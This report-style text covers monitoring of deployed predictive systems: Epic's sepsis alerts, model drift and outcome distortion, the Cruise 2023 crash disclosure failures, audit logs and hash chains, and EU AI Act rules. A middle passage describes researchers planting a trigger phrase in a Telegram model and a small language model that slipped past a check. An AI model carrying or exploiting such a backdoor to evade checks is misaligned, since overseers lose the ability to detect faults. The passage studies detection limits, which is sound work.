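In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems.

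| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

One week after the first case, the number of alerts was still normal, but it had begun to rise relative to the number of patients because the hospitals were emptying. Staff who tracked only the total would have noticed the change later than staff who tracked this ratio.

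The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the 3,525 absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase to 21% must have another cause. The remaining patients may have been more likely to develop sepsis, or the model may have flagged other effects of COVID-19 as sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their data cannot be used to separate these explanations, and the alerts may even have been right more often than before.

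The pause was defensible either way. Nurses had less time for each patient, and many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, while COVID-19 is viral. Michigan could also do without the alerts because its staff could still look for sepsis themselves. But the hospital depended on nurses to notice the problem and on someone with the authority to act on their complaints.

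### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that combines many small decision trees and that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For each system, the researchers chose the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

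| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and on every measure. On the same visits, the old version had AUCs of 65% to 84%, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. In the cases the new version caught, its alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first relevant orders, depending on the site.

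The thresholds differ so much that one hospital cannot safely copy another's. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

These figures measure only whether a flagged patient developed sepsis at some point in the stay. Wong and colleagues calculated that if every score above the threshold triggered a separate alert, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts considerably but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

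The study did not examine whether the new version saves lives, though sepsis alerts in general may. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis with mortality data from 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems but did not assess Epic's model separately. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that with a different system, TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours than when they did not. Staff may respond fastest to the clearest and most treatable cases, which may explain some of the difference.

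By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

### What a hospital can monitor, and how soon

A hospital can monitor several signals that a model no longer fits its patients. The signals available soonest reveal the least about accuracy. The delays below are rough estimates for a sepsis model.

| Signal | Delay | What it can miss |
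|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Minutes to hours | Values that are present but wrong |
| Distribution of inputs, such as age or heart rate | Days | A change in what the same values mean |
| Alert rate | Days to weeks | Whether the alerts are right |
| Sensitivity and calibration | Weeks to months | Errors in the diagnoses used for comparison |
| Deaths and length of stay | A month or more | Whether the model caused the change |

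Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new version's scores in the first hour after a patient arrives if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand. Wong and colleagues left these patients out of the accuracy figures. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. No model could have given these patients much warning, but a hospital with a slow laboratory has more of them, and it can measure its laboratory's delay on the first day.

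Changes in input distributions take longer to detect because a hospital has to see enough patients to tell a trend from a busy weekend. Some changes are also harmless. For example, a new maternity ward lowers the average patient age, but the model may remain just as accurate for everyone else.

Measuring a model's sensitivity and calibration requires confirmed diagnoses, which small hospitals collect slowly. A hospital needs about 100 sepsis cases to tell whether a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50% is more than chance. Michigan, which had around 11 cases a day in the 2026 study, would need nine days, plus the time to establish each diagnosis. A hospital with one case a day would need more than three months.

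Slow changes are even harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. On patients from 2017 to 2019, it missed one more sepsis case in every 11 and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients than it had in the earlier period. A decline spread over nearly a decade would hardly show from one month to the next.

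To shorten the wait for outcomes, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival after five days. The hospital then gets its first evidence 25 days sooner, but this evidence is useful only if a model that gets worse at predicting 30-day survival also gets worse at predicting five-day survival.

### How treatment distorts the outcome data

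Once doctors act on alerts, the hospital's records no longer show what would have happened without the alerts (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*). If a doctor treats a flagged patient early enough to prevent sepsis, the records show an alert and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm.

The opposite error, counting a false alarm as correct, also occurs. Researchers usually identify sepsis from records that show organ dysfunction together with a suspected infection, and they infer the suspicion from an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt clinicians to order both. A patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason then meets the definition of sepsis because of the alert.

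Suppose that 100 patients trigger alerts and 20 of them are about to develop sepsis. Treatment prevents it in eight, so the records show only 12 cases. Among the other 80 patients, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 30, and eight of these have organ dysfunction from another cause, so the records count them as having sepsis. This brings the total back to 20, but it includes eight patients who never had sepsis and omits the eight who benefited most from the alerts. The first effect alone would make 12% of alerts appear correct, and the second alone 28%. If Epic or the hospital retrained the model on these records, it would learn to give low scores to patients like the eight who avoided sepsis because of the alerts.

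Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such effects may have inflated the new version's accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the four health systems introduced the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four had already used alerts from the old version, so comparing rates before and after cannot reveal a distortion that both versions cause.

A cleaner test runs the model silently, calculating scores without showing them to anyone. Ideally, both versions would have run this way, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Silent testing is much easier before a hospital starts using a model's alerts, because afterwards somebody has to justify withholding alerts that might help patients.

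### Failures that tests before deployment cannot reveal

Even perfect data on past outcomes may not show how a model will behave under new conditions. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove this for one class of failure. They argue that certifying a model also requires evidence about how it reaches its predictions.

Suppose a sepsis model has an input for whether a patient is in a tent ward, but the hospital has never had one, so the input is 0 for every patient in the test data. One version of the model ignores the input, and another adds 8 to the log-odds of sepsis when it is 1. Each test patient gets the same score from both versions, so the versions have the same accuracy, AUC and calibration. If a pandemic then forces the hospital to put up tents, the second version will give a risk of 99.6% for a patient in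 a tent whose real risk is 7%.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The person checking the model has inputs, correct answers and predictions from before deployment, but no later data.
- This person can't look inside the model.
- The harmful input has no effect on any of the test data. A second theorem extends the result to inputs that vary slightly, where the two versions differ slightly in tests.

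Under these conditions, no check can distinguish the two versions better than chance. The theorem proves that such pairs of models exist, but not that they are common. In a simulation with a planted weight of 8, the two models performed identically in every test before deployment, but the faulty model's accuracy then fell from 82% to 41%.

Monitoring inputs or outcomes after deployment can still help, because the checks in the theorem use only inputs and outcomes from before deployment. In the example, a simple program could raise an alarm when the first patient with a 1 in the tent field arrives, and the false alerts would show up later in the outcome data. Shakhovska and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover monitors with access to live data or monitors that read the model's internal workings.

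The theorem matters most for hospitals that buy a closed model. They cannot examine its weights, so they depend on the vendor, or an independent auditor who can examine them, to rule out this kind of fault before deployment.

### The competence envelope in practice

Shakhovska and colleagues use the term competence envelope for the range of conditions in which a model passes two checks. It is similar to an operating domain, but with measured boundaries. In the first check, the model gives sets of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and it passes if they do so at least 88% of the time. The second check compares each input's influence on the model with a reference profile, and the model fails if the difference is above 0.20.

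They tested the idea mainly on social media posts, not on sepsis patients. One model predicted which of 30,066 Telegram messages about war would be forwarded most. The first figure fell from 93% to 82% between January and May as the news changed, while the second check hardly changed. When the researchers cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, the difference measured by the second check rose from 0.13 to 0.33, and the model failed that check. The first check missed this problem.

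The researchers also sabotaged the Telegram model by adding a rare phrase to some of its training messages. Appending the phrase then made the model misclassify 88% of messages, compared with 28% without the sabotage. The model still passed the first check, and its measured accuracy even rose from 73% to 89%. The difference in the second check rose, as it should, from 0.10 to 0.18, but this was below the limit of 0.20, so the sabotaged model would still have passed.

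In a similar test with a small language model, the second check missed the sabotage too, because the researchers ran it only on inputs without the trigger phrase. Access to a model's inner workings is therefore not enough if nobody checks the model under the conditions that activate the fault.

Their most practical result for a hospital is a monitor that needs no outcome data after deployment. It combines changes in the model's inputs and explanations with the model's uncertainty. In two collections of posts, its warnings tended to rise with the error rate, although only a handful of periods could be compared. When the Telegram model answered only the 70% of cases that the monitor rated safest, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%, but somebody would still have to handle the other 30%.

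### TrustMix: moving towards a fallback prediction

Withholding an answer is one way to handle an unfamiliar case. TrustMix, a method by Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, instead moves the prediction gradually towards a fallback that the operator has chosen beforehand. It first measures how far a case lies from the average training example in the model's internal representation, taking into account how much the training examples vary. A small additional network turns this distance into a trust value *T* between 0 and 1. By design, *T* can never rise as the distance grows, and it approaches 0 for extreme distances. The basic formula is

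> blended prediction = *T* × model's prediction + (1 − *T*) × fallback prediction

Suppose the model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 90%, and the fallback is the hospital's base rate of 7%. With *T* = 0.2, the blended risk is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 7% = 23.6%.

| Trust in the model | Blended risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 48.5% |
| 0.2 | 23.6% |
| 0 | 7% |

For tasks with fixed categories, such as sepsis or no sepsis, Ziomek and colleagues blend the raw scores from which the model calculates probabilities and allow for uncertainty in those scores, so the result for this patient would differ from 23.6%. In their comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, blending probabilities directly gave worse calibration.

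TrustMix works with an existing model and uses ordinary validation data to learn how quickly to reduce trust, without examples of unfamiliar cases. Its most consistent benefit was better calibration. On badly corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 29 to 19 percentage points. In all the image-classification tests, its calibration on corrupted images was the best or statistically tied with the best. Its results on a second measure, the probability assigned to the right answer, were mixed.

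To use this method, a hospital would have to check that the distance indicates where the model is likely to be wrong. Distance correlated with error in every task, but the correlation ranged from 0.49 for photographs of faces to only 0.08 for predicting a ship's engine power. The hospital would also have to check that the fallback suits the new conditions, a requirement that Ziomek and colleagues stress.

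In a pandemic, last year's base rate may be too low. If 20% of current patients develop sepsis, the blended risk in the example should be 34%, not 23.6%. With an alert threshold of 30%, the outdated base rate would suppress the alert for a patient for whom the model predicts sepsis with near certainty. That prediction may be wrong, but a risk of 23.6% on the screen looks like an ordinary, moderately worrying result. A hospital should therefore also show staff that the case is unfamiliar and have a nurse examine the patient. Ziomek and colleagues did not test TrustMix on clinical data, so its value for sepsis prediction is unknown.

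### The price of alarms

*Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* defines alert fatigue as an inadequate response to alerts because they are frequent and burdensome. It is the opposite of automation bias. Because of alert fatigue, a less sensitive model can help more patients.

At the Michigan rates, 1,000 stays produce 180 alerts, of which 23 are right. If nurses follow up half of them, they find about 11 or 12 cases. Suppose that a higher threshold produces only 60 alerts, of which 15 are right, and that nurses follow up 80% of these. They then find 12 cases by following up 48 alerts instead of 90. The response rates are invented, but a hospital can measure its own and use them to choose a threshold.

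Pop-up alerts get a quick response but interrupt work, while staff can easily overlook a score on a dashboard, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. A list of high-risk patients that a team reviews once per shift falls between the two, and suits predictions for the whole stay better than those for the next four hours.

Alarms about the model itself involve the same trade-off. Suppose a hospital checks 20 signals every week, such as the alert rate on each ward, and investigates any that differ from their usual average by more than two standard deviations. Even if nothing has changed, normal variation triggers about one investigation a week. A limit of three standard deviations reduces this to about one every four months. But if a real change shifts a signal by two standard deviations, the hospital takes about six weeks on average to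 notice it, compared with two weeks under the two-standard-deviation limit.

The hospital can use both limits by responding differently to each. When a signal passes the lower limit, an analyst spends an hour checking for missing data or a new kind of patient. When it passes the higher limit, a named doctor decides the same day whether to pause the alerts, and ward staff know how they will screen for sepsis in the meantime.

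## The Cruise crash of October 2023: reconstructing and reporting what the system did

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over. The car's cameras recorded this clearly, but two of Cruise's main regulators left the company's first briefings without knowing that the car had dragged her.

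Cruise (2024) later published two investigations in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and GM, examined what Cruise had told regulators. It drew on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors, but did not interview any regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed what the car had done.

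### The crash second by second

A woman was crossing 5th Street against a red light when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The robotaxi was in the next lane, about level with the Nissan. The table gives Exponent's times relative to the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian and carries her on its bonnet and roof |
| −1.17 s | She comes off the Nissan |
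| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | The traction control reacts because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 s | A fault monitor notices a difference in wheel rotation and orders a stop |
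| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, having reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) with her underneath |

The first impact was probably unavoidable. To prevent it, the robotaxi would have had to request braking at least 0.78 s beforehand, which was the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane. Exponent estimates that a human driver needs 1.1 to 1.6 s to react even to an expected hazard, and at this speed another 1.1 to 1.2 s to stop. However, the software missed a chance to prepare because it predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian separately and did not consider that the two might collide. Exponent counts this as a contributing factor.

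For the second movement, however, Exponent judges that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

### How the fallback added harm

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a fallback based on its estimate of the collision's severity, which depended partly on where the car had been hit. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. After a side impact, the car was to pull over to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. This rule is reasonable because a car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor scrape may cause a second crash.

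Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car, wrongly registered a side impact, and carried out the fallback that would have been correct for one.

A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software calculated that the car still had to move. If the software had identified the point of impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

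The fault monitor that ended the dragging checked for mechanical problems. Cruise ranked faults in five "degraded states" by how well the car could still drive, from those that let it finish its shift to those that required it to stop in its lane immediately. The scale did not cover a car that could drive normally but would injure someone by moving. According to Quinn Emanuel's interviews, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the next day that it was good the car had detected interference with its tyre, because otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) or a whole block while looking for a place to pull over.

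The car had better evidence from a camera on its left side, which showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. Remote staff could not have helped, because the car stood still for only about 0.05 s before moving again. They gave their first input after the final stop.

A safer rule would keep a car still after any contact with a person until somebody has looked at the camera images. This would leave more cars stopped in traffic, as in the San Francisco blackout, but collisions with people are much rarer than dark traffic lights. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said the updated version would have remained stationary in this crash. The day after the crash, engineers had raised the idea of grounding the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief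 operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

### A recording that nobody knew was ready

Cruise's car recorded the crash well, but giving people access to the recording and telling others what it showed were separate tasks. The next table follows those two tasks through 3 October, the day after the crash. Cruise had to inform California's DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

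| Time | Inside Cruise | Outside Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 12:16 am | Staff draft a statement that the car stopped immediately after the impact | |
| 2:14 am | The full video is ready, but nobody receives a notification | |
| 2:23 am | A contractor's photos from the scene are in the incident database | |
| 3:45 am | An engineer tells a chat channel with 77 members that the car moved after the impact | |
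| 6:00 am | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging | |
| 6:28 am | Staff receive a link to the full video | |
| 10:30 am | | Cruise briefs NHTSA without mentioning the dragging |
| 11:30 am | | Cruise briefs the DMV without mentioning it |
| 1:40 pm | | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 pm | | Cruise files a written report with NHTSA that leaves out the dragging |
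| 3:30 pm | | City agencies see the full video and ask about the movement |

The full video lasts 45 seconds and combines footage from nine cameras. Cruise's system prioritised the video because there had been a collision, but notified staff only after processing all of the car's other data, more than four hours later. Until then, most staff relied on a 14-second clip that ended before the second movement. The engineer who raised the alarm at 3:45 am had worked out what happened from technical data at the company's remote assistance centre.

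Information also spread unevenly after that. The chief legal officer said he went into the DMV briefing unaware of the dragging. Two of the four employees who met the city agencies that afternoon had never watched the full video, and one of them described seeing the car move again as a "jolt of lightning". More than 100 employees opened the incident database that day, but its logs do not show who looked at the photos, so an investigator can establish only that these employees had access to the evidence.

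### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video in each briefing, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Notes from a preparatory meeting show that a company lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue". But during the NHTSA briefing, the presenter's internet connection kept interrupting the video. He paused it at the impact to answer questions and, according to at least two participants, never resumed it. None of the six Cruise employees present mentioned what the regulators had missed.

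People still disagree about how much of the video the DMV saw at its briefing. The DMV says the video ended with the car's first stop. All but one of the Cruise employees interviewed said their colleague had shown the full version, though with interruptions. A forensic examination of his computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks it more likely that he showed the full video, but considers the dispute irrelevant because nobody told the DMV about the dragging.

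In the afternoon meeting with the city's transport, fire and police officials, the video played without interruption. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise confirmed that it had, with the woman underneath. The recording was clear enough to inform people who watched it to the end. But some of the DMV's staff had reportedly put their heads in their hands in shock, and they too would have learned of the second movement if Cruise had described it aloud.

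Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging for more ordinary reasons. NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and two company lawyers who took part in the review did not add it. A week later, before the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates and how the pedestrian was. Someone replied "Unfortunately no", referring only to her medical condition, but he took this as an answer to both questions and reported that there was nothing new. In the third report, filed on 3 November after GM had pressed for a fuller account, Cruise stated that the car had pulled the woman forward.

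Reporters got the least information. Cruise showed them a clip that ended at the impact and kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately, even after its senior leaders had discussed the dragging.

### Penalties and the question of intent

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the second movement, which the DMV had learned about from another agency. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million in the case before the California Public Utilities Commission and had offered $75,000.

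NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024). Two months later, Cruise accepted a criminal fine of $500,000 for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually.

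This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The law firm argued that nobody trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have sent the video to NHTSA on the same day. It also recorded second-hand accounts that an employee had felt they "dodged a bullet" when the DMV did not notice. The conclusions may differ partly because Quinn Emanuel considered all of Cruise's dealings with regulators up to January 2024, while the charge concerned a written report. The prosecutors did not say in their announcement who at Cruise had the intent, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. NHTSA had the full recording less than an hour before it received the written report, but leaving the dragging out of that report was still a criminal matter.

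### Access for people outside the company

Cruise published the investigations, but readers can check them only in part. Stanford CIS (2024) criticised the technical analysis as heavily redacted and described Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. The published version includes Exponent's conclusion that the software mistook the point of impact, but long passages on how the collision software works are blacked out. An outside engineer therefore cannot tell whether the same mistake is likely in other collisions. San Francisco had a similar problem when Waymo refused to say how long its cars blocked traffic during the blackout.

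*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much access to crash data can matter to the people harmed. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot driver assistance ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. The car had sent data about the crash to Tesla, but the plaintiffs did not obtain it from the company for years. An expert they hired eventually recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million in damages against it, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

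The jury decided whether Tesla was liable for the crash, so the verdict does not create a general right to crash data. But it shows the weakness of letting the company that built the system also decide whether its records can be found. An operator that buys an AI system can avoid depending on the vendor's goodwill by keeping its own copy of the records, or by including a deadline in the contract for the vendor to hand them over.

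### What the record of an AI decision must contain

An audit trail needs at least eight items. The table shows what each item would contain for the robotaxi's decision to pull over and what an investigator could learn from it.

| Item | Example from the crash | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Laser readings that showed only a raised leg | Whether the data were poor or the software misread them |
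| Model and configuration version | The software release and the faulty map | Which other cars have the same fault |
| Output | "Side impact", so pull over | What the system concluded |
| Confidence | How sure the software was of a side impact | Whether doubt should have kept the car still |
| Limits checked | Whether the car was already in a permitted stopping place | Whether a safeguard failed or was missing |
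| Actions | The movement after the first stop | Whether the machine did what the software ordered |
| Approvals | None before the final stop | Under whose authority the car moved |
| Clock times | Impact, first stop, restart | In what order things happened |

A reconstruction must use the inputs the system received at the time, because a corrected map or a late sensor reading would make its decision look stranger than it was. It also needs a single time standard. Cruise's chat messages used universal time, seven hours ahead of San Francisco, so investigators had to convert them. Quinn Emanuel's report gives two different times, 9:05 and 10:05 am, for the same briefing of the mayor's office.

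In *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making*, a review of research on language model agents that carry out operational work, Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou (2026) would add a ninth item, the outcome. They want each record to link the evidence and the decision to what followed, such as whether an operator later reversed the action. Without that link, nobody can learn from thousands of decisions which kinds tend to go wrong.

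They also distinguish a complete record, which contains everything an auditor needs to reconstruct the decision, from a sufficient one, which shows that the evidence justified the decision at the time. The robotaxi's record was complete enough for Exponent to time events to a hundredth of a second, but it showed that the car moved off on the basis of one visible leg. Operators can apply the same distinction before a system acts. They should not let it act if the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, even if it would log the result well.

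Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou acknowledge that keeping more records creates risks, because records contain sensitive data and attackers may tamper with them. The contractor who photographed the scene in San Francisco was told not to post his pictures in the usual chat channel, and he understood this as a way to protect the injured woman's privacy. A sensible compromise would have been to restrict the pictures but immediately tell everyone who needed to know that the car had moved.

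### Why a language model's outputs must be stored

With conventional software, an investigator can often reconstruct a decision by running the same program on the same data. This is much less dependable with a language model. The model usually chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs with the same input can differ as early as the first sentence.

Switching off the random choice does not always help. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's computers may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling together. If "approve" and "reject" are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its output depends on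 that word.

The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model, and a database that an agent searched in March may give different answers in June. An operator therefore has to store the model's outputs as they occur, along with every tool call and its response. A later run can help test how the model tends to behave in such a case, but it cannot show what the model did at the time.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

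One common kind of tamper-evident log is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text or file into a short code of fixed length. With a good function, the smallest change to the text gives a completely different code, and nobody can in practice find a second text with the same code. Each entry in the chain gets a code calculated from the entry and the previous code:

> h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

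A toy version is easy to check by hand. Suppose the waterworks logs the chlorine dose every ten minutes and gives each entry a code, *H*, which is the last three digits of (7 × the previous code + 13 × the dose). The chain starts from an agreed code of 100. At 03:10 the pump delivers a dose of 80, four times too high, and somebody later changes the 80 in the log to 20.

| Entry | Original dose | Original code | Altered dose | Recalculated code |
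|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 20 | 7 × 100 + 13 × 20 = 960 | 20 | 960 |
| 03:10 | 80 | 7 × 960 + 13 × 80 = 7,760 → 760 | 20 | 7 × 960 + 13 × 20 = 6,980 → 980 |
| 03:20 | 21 | 7 × 760 + 13 × 21 = 5,593 → 593 | 21 | 7 × 980 + 13 × 21 = 7,133 → 133 |

If the forger changes only the dose, an inspector who repeats the calculation gets 980 where the log has 760. If the forger also replaces 760 with 980, the next code no longer matches. Deleting the 03:10 entry or swapping it with another would break the chain in the same way. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, because it is easy to find, by hand, a second dose that gives the same toy code.

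A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every code after the change, producing a consistent new chain that ends in 133. The inspector can expose the forgery only with a copy of the original final code, 593, kept somewhere the forger cannot reach, such as a regulator's server or another company. The inspector also needs this copy to detect entries deleted from the end, because the shortened chain is still valid. If the waterworks sends out a code once an hour, the forger can still rewrite anything logged since the last one.

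A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a stuck sensor reports a dose of 20 while the pump delivers 80, the chain will protect the incorrect entry of 20. It also has no record of an event that was never logged. A program can reveal some of these gaps by writing an entry every ten minutes even when nothing happens, so that a missing entry stands out.

Quinn Emanuel describes shortened copies of the video and incomplete statements, but no alteration of the original recording. A hash chain could have helped officials detect a shortened copy, but it would not have made anyone mention the dragging. Cruise staff had prepared clips of 4, 12, 14 and 21 seconds as well as the full 45-second video. If the car had automatically sent the full file's hash to the DMV, officials could have checked any file they received against it, though they would still have had to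 receive the file.

### Reasons or results?

People who want to trust an AI system disagree about whether they need to know the reasons for its decisions. Some argue that anyone harmed by a decision is entitled to know why it was made, and that engineers cannot correct a fault they do not understand. Others judge the system by its results, as people do with many medicines that are only partly understood. The developer of airline crew-planning software mentioned earlier, who works for a supplier rather than an airline, takes the second view.

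He is one of 18 senior practitioners interviewed in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, which distinguishes four kinds of trust. For a robotaxi, operational trust could correspond to a good record on the road, engineering trust to a carefully reviewed design, statistical trust to a measured failure rate, and containment-based trust to limits that hold even when the software is wrong. The study proposes that safeguards such as traceability should match the authority an organisation gives its AI, because too few create risk and too many create needless friction. This is plausible, but the study presents it as a hypothesis that others still have to test.

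Cruise's record shows the limits of judging by results. Its cars had driven more than five million miles before one was involved in a crash that injured a pedestrian. Even if every mile had been equally informative, that record would be statistically consistent with a true rate of one such injury every 1.7 million miles. The miles also barely tested the fallback, since hardly any of them included a person landing in front of the car.

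A convincing explanation may be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the decision. "The car pulled over because it registered a side impact" is faithful, although there was no side impact. "The car pulled over to make room for the ambulance" sounds sensible but has nothing to do with how the software worked. A language model asked why it refused a refund produces new text, which may be faithful or may just be the kind of reason people usually give. For this reason, Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou warn against confusing explanation with accountability.

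Even well-informed people can accept a plausible but wrong explanation of a failure. Cruise's chief legal officer summarised the DMV's main concern as the car's failure to distinguish a person underneath it from another object, which had led it to pull over. Exponent found that the software responded to every object other than a motor vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so losing track of what the object was did not cause the second movement. Improving only the recognition of people would therefore have left the fault in place.

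Engineers can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and keeping everything else the same. They could replay the crash data in a simulator. If they mark the impact as frontal, the car should stay where it is. If they instead change the label from "unknown object" to "pedestrian", it should still pull over. The same test works for a refund decision if the operator runs the model many times with and without the stated reason. If the model refuses just as often when the customer's booking is within the deadline, the missed deadline was not the reason.

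## What laws and official guidance require of AI in critical operations

Cruise's detailed recordings let engineers reconstruct the crash. From December 2027, EU law will require certain AI systems in critical infrastructure to keep records automatically, allow human oversight and be resilient to faults. Advice from US agencies and their foreign partners addresses many of the same topics but is voluntary.

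In an example of how the texts apply in practice, the utility that runs the imaginary waterworks is considering a second AI system. The system reads 40 pressure and flow sensors and recommends settings for 12 valves in the pipe network every 15 minutes. An operator accepts or rejects each set. The vendor advertises lower energy bills, but the settings also affect safety, because too much pressure can burst a pipe and too little can let dirty groundwater in through leaks.

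### When infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) applies most of its duties to high-risk systems, which it defines using two annexes. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Annex III covers particular uses of AI, including hiring staff and serving as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

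In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) clarified what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

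The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add another condition. AI in infrastructure is high-risk only if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same valve system could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at its neighbour. The utility does not have to tell the vendor its status, because it can write into the contract that the system must meet the high-risk rules.

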